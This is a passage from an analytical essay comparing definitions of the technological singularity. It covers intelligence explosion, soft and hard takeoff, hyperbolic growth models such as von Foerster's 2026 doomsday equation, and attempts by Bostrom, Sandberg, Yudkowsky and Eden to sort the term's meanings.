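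Self-improvement can also be too slow for Runaway. If each generation takes 40 years to design and is 10% more intelligent than the last, machines become about 2.6 times as intelligent in four centuries. People would have plenty of time to study each model.

Authors who all appear to be discussing superintelligence choose differently among these claims.

| Author | What makes it a singularity |
|---|---|
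| Vinge | Overtaking, and progress that is harder to understand as a result; great speed is "just a plausible side effect" |
| Chalmers | Self-improvement that ends in superintelligence |
| Walsh | Self-improvement, with exponential growth that quickly takes machines far past people |
| Thorstad | Self-improvement, with accelerating growth that leaves humanity's fate depending on machines |

The choice of definition can reverse a forecast. In his 2016 article *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh predicted that machines would surpass human intelligence in 30 or 40 years, perhaps because people had painfully programmed much of that ability themselves. He denied only that a runaway increase in machine intelligence was likely. If surpassing human intelligence is enough to count as a singularity, he was predicting one for about the middle of the century.

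In 2010, Chalmers's core meaning was an explosion by Good's mechanism, whether or not machines also became faster. In a later reply to his commentators, he changed the wording slightly, defining a singularity as a "rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence", which makes the speed of the increase part of the definition. Walsh's definition includes the word "exponential", but exponential growth can be slow. Thorstad pointed out that intelligence growing exponentially at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, so Walsh's definition requires fast growth only because it also includes the word "quickly".

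In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter reserved "singularity" for infinite change in finite time and used "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise far beyond the human level. He also considered a whole society of software minds that speeds up together. Its members notice no change, because everything around them has sped up equally, and people outside soon can't make sense of what they see. Since neither group experiences an intelligence explosion, it is unclear whether one has happened. Speed alone would be enough for someone concerned about people being left behind, but not for Chalmers, who stipulated that speed alone doesn't make a mind more intelligent.

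In 2025 Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, of the research group Forethought, divided intelligence explosions by what AI improves. It might improve only its own software, or chip technology as well, or chip production as well as both. New software can be running the same day, whereas a chip factory takes years to build. The feedback loop could therefore run away if it needs only better software, but be fairly slow if it depends on new chip factories.

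It is hard to say what a mind must be better at to count as greater than human. Vinge wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good computer could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test. He evidently didn't think the singularity had arrived, so "greater than human" must mean more than beating people at tests. Chalmers measured machines against present human standards and counted people with electronic brain implants as artificial. Otherwise, if people enhanced themselves as fast as machines improved, no machine would ever be greater than human.

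### A surge

Max More, a philosopher who took part in Hanson's debate, had no doubt that people would eventually build human-level machines. He questioned whether superintelligence would follow quickly, and whether the world would change quickly if it did.

Speeding up a human-level machine might be easy, More thought, but a very fast thinker would still have to run experiments, wait for the results and work with slower minds. Cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and haven't managed to raise themselves to a higher level, and he saw no reason why machines of the same ability should do better. One machine might think faster than one person, but a community of people can divide up a problem. He thought great improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

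Max More wrote, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity." He argued that even a superintelligence that appeared overnight would need money and people's cooperation to do anything large. It would have to deal with companies and institutions, mostly at their pace, which can be slow. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly rose.

The time that experiments take can limit how much a faster mind speeds up progress. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, four of them spent thinking and six on trials. A mind that thinks a million times faster would cut the total to just over six years, making progress less than twice as fast. But this example assumes that a better mind needs as much time for trials as a worse one, which is doubtful. A better mind might choose better experiments, run more of them at once, or replace some with calculation.

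Vinge argued that the transition would be fast because machines would replace trials with simulations. They would run these faster than people can try things out in their heads, much as people had already outpaced natural selection. In his reply to More, he referred back to this reasoning and said that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer". The reasoning answers the point about experiments, at least where simulations are accurate, but not the point about money and institutions, because simulations can't get a bank loan approved.

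Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of whatever does the thinking. He objected that progress accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers then became enormously faster over a century without much increase in the rate of progress. Finney replied that computers might not yet have contributed enough to make a difference, and that within a few decades their total power could exceed that of all human brains. Hanson calculated that the economy might then grow as fast as computing power, doubling every two years. That is far faster than the world economy has ever grown, but he wasn't sure it was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

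Vinge and More disagreed partly over the word "singularity", which More took to mean Runaway. That is why he could accept superintelligence and still deny a singularity. In a message to the mailing list that month, Vinge sorted futures into no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff, so More's surge could be a soft-takeoff singularity. They still disagreed about how long the transition would take.

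On the Adaptation definition, slow institutions are one reason people fall behind. In More's future they also hold back the machines, because an invention that nobody will finance or permit can't change anyone's life. A surge limited in this way might never become too fast for people to adapt to.

### Soft and hard takeoff

A takeoff is usually called soft if it takes years or longer and hard if it takes days or weeks, but authors use different cutoffs. Thorstad reports that Bostrom calls a takeoff "fast" if it takes minutes, hours or days and "moderate" if it takes months or years. Vinge would call a three-year takeoff soft, while Bostrom would call it moderate.

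The LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* gives two reasons why a takeoff might be soft. The learning algorithm might need more than the available hardware can supply, or the machine might need feedback from the world that arrives only in real time. The second reason is the same as More's point about experiments.

Vinge hoped for a soft takeoff but thought a hard one more likely. In September 1998, he ranked a "very hard takeoff" among networks of many small devices as the most likely future. He ranked second a future with no singularity, because people would never learn to manage very complex software. In a later essay, which Gizmodo quotes, he imagined a research group whose experiment "finally gets things right" and transforms the world in hours.

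He gave two reasons for thinking this possible. The first was the Slammer worm, a malicious program that infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about ten minutes in January 2003. The worm shows how fast a finished program can spread, but it copied itself without improving, so it is little evidence of how fast a mind could redesign itself. The second was the rise of humans, who changed the world far faster than other animals could. That rise may have been a hard takeoff from the animals' point of view, but it took tens of thousands of years, which is slow by human standards.

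Whether a takeoff is hard or soft affects what people can do about it. Vinge compared the start of a hard takeoff to an avalanche or an earthquake, and thought it might be impossible to plan for rationally. It might be the side effect of an innocent experiment or the climax of an arms race in which each side took bigger risks as the other caught up. To make a soft takeoff more likely, he favoured using computers to improve human minds, since researchers who improved along with their machines might keep some control over events.

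The softest version Vinge took seriously came from Gregory Stock's book *Metaman*, in which people and their machines together form one larger organism. He recalled that an audience member at a 1982 artificial-intelligence conference thought this had happened centuries ago. In his own 2005 slides, he described humanity as a whole as "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". If a population joined by language and trade counts as a mind, the creation of greater-than-human minds has already happened. Otherwise, anyone using this definition has to explain what such a population lacks that a network of machines would have.

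## Growth that becomes infinite at a definite date

The Finite-time definition says the singularity is the date on which a formula for the growth of some measurable quantity, such as population or economic output, reaches infinity. This definition doesn't require superhuman minds. It uses the word more literally than any other definition, and is the only one that lets people calculate the date.

### Why exponential growth never gets there

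Let x be the quantity, and suppose it grows according to

dx/dt = k·x^(1+e),

where dx/dt is the amount x gains per year, k sets the speed, and e measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. Dividing by x gives the percentage growth rate, k·x^e. If e = 0, that rate stays at k however large x becomes, which is exponential growth. If e is above 0, the rate rises as x rises, which is hyperbolic growth.

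To find when the hyperbolic curve becomes infinite, look at 1/x^e instead of x. It falls by exactly e·k every year, in a straight line. If x starts at x₀, the line reaches zero after

t* = 1/(e·k·x₀^e)

years, and x is then infinite. With x₀ = 1, k = 0.02 and e = 1, growth starts at 2% a year and t* is 50 years.

| Years | Hyperbolic curve (e = 1) | Its growth rate at that point | Exponential curve (e = 0) |
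|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 1 |
| 25 | 2 | 4% | 1.6 |
| 40 | 5 | 10% | 2.2 |
| 45 | 10 | 20% | 2.5 |
| 49 | 50 | 100% | 2.7 |
| 50 | infinite | infinite | 2.7 |

The hyperbolic curve doubles in 25 years, then in 12.5, then in 6.25, and so on, so it doubles infinitely many times within 50 years. The exponential curve takes about 35 years for every doubling, so it never becomes infinite. After a thousand years it stands at about 485 million and is still growing at 2% a year. Exponential progress therefore never produces a singularity of this kind, although Walsh noticed that many people who predict a singularity argue only for exponential growth.

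A quantity can grow faster than exponentially and still never become infinite at a definite date. In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) considers a growth rate that rises only with the logarithm of x. The rate then increases without limit, but x is finite at every date. He adds that Kurzweil's empirical estimates support growth of this type, which would mean that the curves behind Kurzweil's Singularity have no singularity in the mathematical sense.

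At any moment, the time left until t* is 1 divided by the product of e and the current growth rate. An economy growing at 3% a year has 33 years left if e is 1, but 333 years if e is 0.1. So the date depends heavily on e, which is hard to measure.

Whether growth becomes infinite at a definite date does not depend on whether someone counts people singly or in thousands, but it can depend on more drastic changes of scale. Walsh points out that exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Taking logarithms doesn't remove the infinity from a hyperbolic curve, but other changes of scale can remove or create one. Hutter imagines a chess program whose intelligence equals t at time t, on a scale where perfect play scores 1. Its intelligence climbs steadily to 1, but if someone measures the same program by 1/(1 − intelligence), its score becomes infinite at t = 1. An infinity is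 informative only if people had good independent reasons for choosing the scale. They have such reasons for counting heads and dollars, but it is much less clear that they have them for any scale of intelligence.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

The most famous date of this kind has just passed. It comes from *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which collected 24 estimates of world population from roughly the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. The three researchers, from the University of Illinois's electrical engineering department, suspected that people were different because they communicate and can form coalitions against nature, so a larger population might live better and grow faster.

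They chose the curve that minimised the squared errors:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.990,

where N is the number of people and t the year. The typical error was about 7%. The exponent corresponds to an e of about 1.01, so this is nearly the same curve as in the worked example. It becomes infinite when t reaches 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke. The margin of error was five and a half years either way, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

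The world had about 8.3 billion people on that day, according to the projection in TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). The table compares the formula with the dates when the population passed each whole billion.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6 |
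| 2011 | 12 | 7 |
| 2022 | 45 | 8 |

For about thirty years, the formula predicted too few people. Accounts differ on when it failed. TechSpot says the late 1970s, whereas the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to falter only around 1993, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says population was still ahead of the formula in 1994. The accounts probably differ because the growth rate fell below the formula's before the total population did. In 1978 the formula required growth of about 2% a year, and the real rate had already slipped to about 1.8%. But population was still well above the predicted total, which took another fifteen years or so to catch up. After that, the prediction quickly pulled ahead of the real population. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the formula had population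 doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

The trend broke because people had fewer children. Von Foerster and colleagues had predicted that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. Their formula assumed that more people meant faster growth, and TechSpot reports that this link began to weaken in the mid-1960s. By the 1980s, couples in developed countries were having too few children to replace themselves, and birth rates were falling quickly elsewhere. The United Nations now expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in the 2080s, according to Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026).

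Cohen criticizes von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing smaller families. The formula doesn't, but the article ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a kind of thermostat that would hold the average family to just over two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the article with von Foerster and says the forecast was tongue-in-cheek, meant to show that past trends are a poor guide to systems that regulate themselves. The article partly supports this, since its forecast holds only "if" population keeps growing as before. But von Foerster and colleagues expected a peoplo-stat to be extraordinarily difficult to set up, and in most countries birth rates fell without one.

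"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also runs the formula backwards, which puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, more than ten times the age of the universe. The formula fits two thousand years of population data well, but it gives absurd results both in the distant past and as it approaches the date when population becomes infinite.

### Dates for the world economy

The economist Michael Kremer suggested in 1993 that population grew hyperbolically for so long because more people have more ideas, and better technology then feeds still more people. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in a 2019 essay (carried by SSC Podcast, 2019) that this loop broke around 1960, when extra wealth stopped producing extra people. Machines that could do research might restore it, because money can buy more machines. Alexander labelled the later parts of the essay "very speculative", but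 the argument explains why a failed population forecast still interests people who write about AI. It is also a reason to look at output instead of population.

In 2001, the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted curves that become infinite at a definite date to population estimates covering two thousand years, estimates of world output, and long series of share prices. In some of the fits, they let the curve wobble faster and faster as the date approached. The fits to population and output both gave a date of about 2052, give or take ten years. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, since population growth caused most of the rise in output for most of history. Adding wobbles to a curve also lets it fit almost any bumpy series more closely. Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had already peaked around 1970, and took this to mean that the change to a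 new regime had begun.

In 2020 David Roodman, of the foundation Open Philanthropy, added random shocks to the hyperbolic equation and fitted it to estimates of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) going back to 10,000 BC. In his model, a shock such as a plague sets back all the centuries after it, whereas an ordinary fit treats it as a stray point with no effect on later ones. The fitted model was almost certain to reach infinity eventually, with a median date of 2047. Roodman did not expect infinite output, but he concluded that the world economy has been unstable over the long run and might explode or collapse.

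The equation offers a rough check on that date. An economy whose output will become infinite in 28 years should be growing at about 3.6% a year if e is 1, or about 7% if e is 0.5. In 2019 the world economy grew by less than 3%, which was too slow to be on course, though the shocks in Roodman's model could still let it catch up.

The old data are also weak. Early population figures are based on sparse archaeology and on assumptions about how many people the land could support, and early output figures derive largely from the population figures. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2020 that we can't tell from such data whether growth followed one smooth hyperbolic curve or came in a few separate bursts. Hanson had already proposed such bursts. He estimated, in figures Hutter quotes, that the economy doubled every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years among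 farmers, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Growth within each era is exponential, so it would never become infinite at a definite date, although a single curve drawn through all three eras appears to. Another burst might bring a doubling every month or even every week, but growth would still be finite.

Recent data have weakened the case further. TechSpot reports that adding United Nations figures up to 2023 reduces the association between population size and growth rate. These years are a tiny part of the record, but they include the largest populations, which matter most for a claim about what happens as the population gets large.

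In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, circulated in 2015 and published in revised form in 2021, the economist William Nordhaus asked what an economy would look like on its way to a singularity, rather than extending a curve. He took a singularity to mean growth above 20% a year. In his model, the outcome depends on how easily computers can replace other inputs. If they replace them easily, cheap computing takes over more and more of production and growth accelerates. If they don't, the inputs that remain scarce limit growth, much as a restaurant that can't find a cook would gain little from free computing.

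Nordhaus derived several signs of an approaching singularity, including faster productivity growth, faster wage growth and a rising share of income going to owners of capital, and checked them mainly against American statistics. Most were absent. Capital's share of income was rising, and so was information technology's share of the capital stock, but at recent rates they would take roughly a century to reach the levels his model requires. He concluded that the singularity was not near. These tests are better evidence than a fitted curve because they could have given the opposite result. But they could also miss an approaching singularity, since an economy might show few of these signs until shortly before machines became good enough to replace most workers.

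Kendiukhov observes that Nordhaus does not distinguish growth that becomes infinite at a definite date from growth that only becomes very fast. An economy growing steadily at 25% a year would pass Nordhaus's threshold and double about every three years, but it would never have a singularity under the Finite-time definition. Later economists studying AI have mostly followed Nordhaus, asking whether growth could reach something like 30% a year.

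### When the designers are machines

Good's argument that machines could design better machines resembles Kremer's loop, with machines in place of people. A version by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Hutter quotes, starts from computing speeds that double every two years. Once machines as capable as people do the research, their speed doubles after two years. They then work twice as fast, so the next doublings take one year, six months, three months and so on. Including the first two years, the intervals add up to four years.

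This assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. In the 1998 debate, Hanson found the same assumption in the scenario of an engineer that keeps making itself 1% smarter. If that task never gets harder, the engineer's intelligence becomes infinite in finite time. But people usually make the easy improvements first. Students learn the most valuable concepts early, and factory workers improve more slowly the more they practice.

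The growth equation shows how much harder the task has to get. Suppose designers with twice the ability do twice as much work in a year, and k is 0.02 as before.

| When ability doubles, the next 1% takes | e | Ability after 40 years | Becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same work | 1 | 5 | after 50 years |
| 1.4 times the work | 0.5 | 2.8 | after 100 years |
| twice the work | 0 | 2.2 | never |
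| four times the work | −1 | 1.8 | never |

So Hanson is right that an explosion can be prevented if improvements get harder, but only if they get harder at least as fast as the designers get better. By this measure, the eighteen-fold fall in chip research productivity that Thorstad cites is less discouraging than it looks. Over the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, rising about three-million-fold, so each doubling made the next only about 15% harder. If designers' ability had risen in proportion to the number of transistors, e would have been about 0.8.

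Hanson pointed out that chip progress had not accelerated, even though engineers had been getting better computers for decades. The human part of the work stayed about as slow as before, and better chips did not make the engineers proportionately more capable. The main thing the equation can't show is whether machines that do all of the work would escape this limit.

In Kendiukhov's model, machine ability grows exponentially while people design the machines, because the designers' ability is fixed. Once machines match people, they become the designers, and growth turns hyperbolic. As an illustration, he measures ability by computing speed and assumes that it doubles every 18 months and that people start out a hundred times more capable. The machines catch up after about 10 years, and their ability becomes infinite about 2.2 years later. Each further factor of ten in people's lead would add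 only about five years, so even a large error in estimating the brain's ability changes the date relatively little. The result depends far more on how the growth rate changes with the designer's ability. If the rate doesn't rise with that ability, or rises only with its logarithm, the model has no singular date.

Today's trend also cannot show which case is real, because the model produces the same exponential growth for any value of e as long as people do the designing. Kendiukhov suggests watching for growth that starts to accelerate before machines match people, since machines would probably take over the design work gradually.

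He distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which it approaches infinity in finite time. He prefers the strong definition because people can always dispute which level of intelligence counts, whereas a curve that goes to infinity passes every level. His further claim, that a strong singularity would bring every other kind with it, is too broad. It follows for definitions that set a level of machine intelligence, but not for those about how people cope. The strong definition also remains vague, because it needs no agreed threshold but still requires someone to choose a scale for measuring intelligence.

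### What a predicted infinity is good for

An obvious objection to this definition is that nothing physical becomes infinite. Hutter thinks the laws of physics will probably prevent a singularity in the strict sense, and Kendiukhov accepts that machine intelligence can't reach infinity. Taken literally, the definition describes something that will almost certainly never happen. Vinge's idea of the singularity did not rely on infinite growth.

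The usual reply is that the infinity is a sign that the model will break down. Johansen and Sornette, whom Kendiukhov quotes, call singularities "mathematical idealizations" that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". If a formula fits the data and leads to infinity in 2052, it must stop fitting before then, so something about the world must change. Hutter adds that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would reasonably approximate a true singularity.

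The first half of the reply is sound, but it gives less information than it seems to. An infinity sets the latest date by which a trend must fail, and the trend may fail long before then. Under the 1960 formula, the population would reach one person per square metre of land only about eleven hours before it became infinite. Human reproduction would have fallen behind the formula earlier, since from about the middle of 2025 the formula has the population doubling in under nine months. The world's population growth rate actually peaked in 1968, 58 years before the formula's infinite date.

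The reply also leaves open what kind of change to expect. Population growth did enter a new regime, in which couples had two children instead of five, so anyone who counts every such failure as a singularity has to include this change.

The choice of which trend to extrapolate is also a problem. Chislenko remarked in Hanson's debate that people first watched population, then energy use, then expansion into space, then computer memory and speed. Growth in population and energy use slowed, and people turned to computers before expansion into space had time to slow. He thought people naturally pay most attention to trends that are about to peak. As an example of extrapolating temporary growth, he described calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

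### Whose clock?

Hutter asked whether an intelligence explosion has happened if nobody, inside or outside, experiences one. For hyperbolic growth, the part of the question about insiders has an exact answer.

If a society of software minds and its whole virtual world sped up along the curve in the worked example, the minds would start at human speed and run five times as fast after 40 outside years. By then they would have lived through about 80 years, and after 49 outside years, about 196. They would live through infinitely many more years during the one outside year that remained, so they would never reach the singularity, which has a date only in outside time. The outside world would seem to them to slow down and almost stop. Measured in the years they live through, their own speed would rise by a steady 2% a year, which is exponential growth.

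Hutter notes that this reverses what happens at a black hole. An astronaut who falls into one reaches the singularity in a finite time by their own watch, while a distant observer never sees the fall end.

Growth becomes infinite at a definite date on the outsiders' clock, but they may not be able to tell what they are looking at. Hutter expects them to record the insiders' activity and study it in slow motion for a while, falling further and further behind. The insiders would have good reason to compress their data, and perfectly compressed data look like random noise. Eventually the outsiders could measure little more than heat, and Hutter doubts that they would connect it with intelligence.

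Hutter's definition requires that whatever becomes infinite be observable. Computing speed might qualify, if physics allowed it to become infinite and someone outside could measure it. The insiders' intelligence would not, because speeding up a mind and its surroundings by the same amount doesn't improve its decisions.

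## How the definitions have been sorted, and whether to keep the word

By the 1990s "singularity" had so many meanings that the people who used it began to sort them. In September 1998 Hanson told a mailing list that he had asked only about Vinge's version "exactly to avoid this elephant that becomes all things to all people".

### Four attempts at sorting

Bostrom's contribution to Hanson's debate separated three things that authors had called the singularity, sometimes the same author on different occasions. Tyler's *The Singularity is Nonsense*, an essay against the word, quotes his list:

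- Verticality is a time when technology develops extremely fast.
- Superintelligence is the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- Unpredictability is a time beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

Unpredictability is the Horizon definition in its strictest form. Superintelligence is a little narrower than the definition of that name used so far, because Vinge also counted people with enhanced minds. Verticality matches none of the five definitions. An "extremely fast" speed is still finite, so it doesn't meet the Finite-time definition, and Bostrom didn't compare the speed with how fast people adjust, which the Adaptation definition requires.

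Sandberg had a different list of three at about the same time: the horizon; the inflexion point, where progress starts to slow down; and "transcension", in which people turn themselves into something more than human and unknowable. The Australian writer Damien Broderick, who passed the list on in Hanson's debate, thought that transcension and the horizon look alike only because of our ignorance. Transcension happens to people, whereas a horizon is a limit on what observers know, which they could reach without anyone becoming more than human.

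Yudkowsky instead sorted the arguments into three schools of thought in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He named advocates of each: Kurzweil for Accelerating Change, Vinge for the Event Horizon, and Good and himself for the Intelligence Explosion. Sandberg's later survey has the longest list, with nine meanings found in the literature. The table matches all four lists to the five definitions.

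| Definition | Bostrom | Sandberg, early | Yudkowsky | Sandberg, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | none | none | none | none |
| Horizon | Unpredictability | prediction horizon | Event Horizon | prediction horizon |
| Irrelevance | none | none | none | none |
| Superintelligence | Superintelligence | transcension | Intelligence Explosion | intelligence explosion; emergence of superintelligence |
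| Finite-time | none | none | none | infinite progress |
| No match | Verticality | inflexion point | Accelerating Change | accelerating change; self-improving technology; phase transition; complexity disaster; inflexion point |

Sandberg's longer list adds ideas that the others lack. One is a phase transition, a shift to a new form of organisation, as when single cells joined to form animals. Another is a complexity disaster, a crisis in a society whose parts are so interconnected that it is both very productive and very unstable. Sandberg also noted that a singularity could be local or global, so two people who agree on one of the nine meanings might still disagree about whether a breakthrough inside one company would count.

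None of the lists includes the Adaptation or Irrelevance definitions, perhaps because the people who drew them up were mainly interested in what technology would do, while these two definitions concern what happens to people. Yudkowsky came closest when he listed Toffler under Accelerating Change, but he put a question mark after the name, rightly, because Toffler cared less about the pace of change than about the people who had to live with it.

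### Where the schools collide

Yudkowsky gave each school a core claim and a strong claim. The core claims are that technology feeds on itself and so speeds up, that minds smarter than ours would make the future different in kind, and that such minds could design still smarter ones. These support each other. The strong claims are:

- Accelerating Change: progress follows smooth curves, so people can say fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive.
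- Event Horizon: to know what a smarter mind would do, you would have to be as smart as it is, so the future after such minds appear is absolutely unpredictable.
- Intelligence Explosion: improvement spreads like a nuclear chain reaction, with each gain in intelligence triggering, on average, more than one further gain of similar size.

A chain of improvements may never end if each improvement triggers more than one other on average. If each triggers 0.9 others, a chain that starts with one improvement has about ten in total on average, and at 0.99 it has about a hundred.

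Yudkowsky argued that the schools' strong claims tend to contradict each other. Somebody who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, is making a prediction that the Event Horizon school considers impossible. The Intelligence Explosion school would expect progress to outpace the trend long before then.

The first conflict arises only for forecasts beyond the horizon. Someone can consistently follow a curve up to 2045 and put a horizon there, but can't then make a forecast for 2046. Yudkowsky didn't spell out the conflict between the other two schools, but they do conflict, because "intelligence will surge until it reaches physical limits" is itself a prediction about minds smarter than ours. A believer in both could reasonably say that we can foresee the speed of the surge and not the behaviour of the resulting minds, but would then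 have to give up the claim "absolutely unpredictable".

### Acceleration plus discontinuity plus superintelligence

Amnon Eden, of a think tank called the Sapience Project, organised conference sessions on the singularity from 2009 because he couldn't tell what its critics were attacking. In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), he tried to reconcile the competing definitions, and concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share three features: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence.

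Eden's later definition differs from the one Eden, Steinhart and colleagues gave in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), which didn't mention superintelligence. Eden explains in a footnote that they took it to be implied. Thorstad instead takes a more general template from the earlier work, in which some quantity grows at an accelerating rate until it causes a break in history. He uses intelligence as the quantity, but it could also be economic output. A runaway economy with no superhuman minds would then fit the template but not Eden's later definition.

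The terms in the formula are also ambiguous. A quantity that goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 grows by a larger amount each time but always by 100%, so whether it accelerates depends on whether one measures amounts or percentages. "Discontinuity" is more ambiguous still, since Eden uses it for a turning point in history, for the point where IQ scores stop meaning anything, and for an event horizon that people can't see past. The last of these is Bostrom's Unpredictability, so the formula leaves open whether a singularity must be unpredictable.

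Eden also found the word "superintelligence" ambiguous. Writers who use it to mean machines often describe one of the greatest threats to human existence, while those who mean enhanced people usually describe an escape from disease and ageing. He blamed much of the confusion in the debate on mixing up the two meanings.

His claim about "all careful" accounts is also hard to test, because a defender can dismiss any account with a part missing as not careful. Sandberg describes one that looks careful enough, a sketch by Yudkowsky in which nothing accelerates. Suppose the least and most able people score 90 and 110 on some scale (the numbers are invented), and machines start at zero and gain 2 points every year. For 45 years they are below everybody, and people hardly notice the difference between one stupid machine and another. Then the machines pass the whole human range in ten years, which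 looks sudden even though the rate never changed. Vinge made the same point when he said that computers would one day be as smart as humans, "but only briefly".

### When one part fails to turn up

Any of Eden's three parts could be missing. Acceleration is missing in the example just given, and superintelligence would be missing if rapid growth ended in a crisis before anyone built a superhuman mind. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity. He ranks galaxies, animals and machines by how much energy flows through each gram of them per second, and on this measure human brains, societies and our devices have become comparable. He sees no reason to think the next step will matter more than earlier ones did.

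Eden counts this as a powerful argument against the singularity. But Chaisson's abstract, reproduced on the book's blog *Singularity Hypotheses*, refers to "the approaching technological singularity" and calls it "neither more nor less significant than many other earlier singularities". So Eden treats Chaisson as denying that there will be a singularity, while Chaisson thinks there have already been many. They could still disagree about this even if they agreed on every event of the next century.

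In 1998, Bostrom asked what we should conclude if technology advanced extremely fast and superhuman machines arrived, but people could still predict a good deal. Would there have been no singularity, or would there have been one that Vinge had described wrongly?

Scientists have kept some words after the ideas behind them proved wrong and dropped others. "Atom" comes from a Greek word for something that can't be cut, and physicists kept the word after they learned to split atoms. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed a planet inside Mercury's orbit, later called Vulcan, to explain an oddity in how Mercury moves. When Einstein explained the oddity in 1915 without a planet, astronomers concluded that Vulcan didn't exist, rather than using the name for the curvature of spacetime. Chemists had found many uses for atoms that didn't depend on their being indivisible, whereas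 the idea of Vulcan depended on its being a planet.

The singularity is harder to settle in this way, because there is no agreed event to point at yet. Whether it happened in Bostrom's case depends on which part of the description was essential, and Vinge's writings support both answers. If superhumanity is "the essence of the Singularity", as he wrote in 1993, then the singularity happened and he was wrong about what it would be like. But one of the two points he kept in 1998 was that progress would become less understandable, and in Bostrom's case that might not happen. Vinge regarded great speed as a side effect, so only the failure of Verticality would clearly leave his singularity intact.

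Bostrom called his question purely verbal, though worth clearing up so that people didn't talk past one another. One way to check whether a dispute is verbal is to ban the word and see what disagreement is left. Suppose two people in 2050 look back at forecasts from 2035. If they agree on which forecasts came true, but one says "no singularity" and the other says "a predictable singularity", they disagree only about the word. If they disagree about whether the forecasts came true, they still disagree without the word, and they can settle it by checking the forecasts.

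Most arguments about the singularity mix questions about the world with purely verbal ones. "Does superhuman intelligence make the future unpredictable?" is a question about the world, whatever anyone calls the result. A purely verbal question can also matter if something depends on the word. If those two people had bet $1,000 on "a singularity by 2050", who paid would depend on the definition. But the sensible remedy is to write better terms, since no discovery about machines could reveal what they had meant.

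### What is wrong with the word

One complaint is that the word "singularity" makes people think of infinity. Peter McCluskey, another commentator in Hanson's debate, thought the idea did some good by shaking people out of expecting steady progress. He preferred them to expect an S-shaped curve, but found that the word encouraged the more apocalyptic among them to imagine a sudden vertical jump. Vinge agreed, saying the name's greatest weakness was probably that it "implies that something is going infinite", which he had certainly not meant.

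The same association misleads some sceptics. Sandberg complained that they assume a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and so dismiss the whole subject as physically impossible. Reminding them that mathematical singularities needn't be infinite does little to help those who aren't mathematicians.

Discussion also tends to stop once the word comes up. Bostrom objected that strict unpredictability would leave people no reason to try to steer events. Sandberg made a related complaint about transcension, which he considered the most dangerous of his three early meanings. He said discussions of it often stopped at "we cannot predict anything", much as a religious discussion may stop at the will of God, and left many people feeling helpless. The novelist Ramez Naam had described an optimistic version of this problem in a debate with the writer George Dvorsky (Dvorsky and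 Naam, in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*). He said people presented the Singularity as the answer to illness, climate change and poverty without saying how it would solve any of them.

The worst problem is that the meaning can change in the middle of an argument. Tyler, in *Against The Singularity*, complained that the constant redefinition gives critics a "moving target". It can also mislead the person making the argument:

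1. Technological progress is accelerating.
2. Accelerating progress leads to a singularity.
3. The singularity is when machines become more intelligent than people.
4. Nobody can see past a singularity.
5. So nobody can predict anything about the world after machines become more intelligent than people.

Each step resembles something a serious author has said. But "singularity" means infinite speed in step 2, superhuman machines in step 3 and a horizon in step 4. Without the word, step 2 is the claim that accelerating progress becomes infinitely fast at some date, which is false of exponential growth. Step 3 is the claim that machines also overtake people on that date, which nothing in the argument supports. Step 4 is the claim that machines smarter than people would make the future unpredictable. That is the conclusion itself, and the first three steps do not support it. Defending it requires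 something like Vinge's comparison with goldfish, and then an answer to Hanson's reply.

Vinge's 1993 essay makes a similar argument more carefully. It moves from accelerating progress to a change "comparable to the rise of human life on Earth", but Vinge names greater-than-human intelligence as the cause, so he doesn't rely on a steep curve alone. Sandberg still found several meanings of the word in the essay, and a reader who remembers only the beginning and the end could easily remember it as the five-step version.

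### Other names

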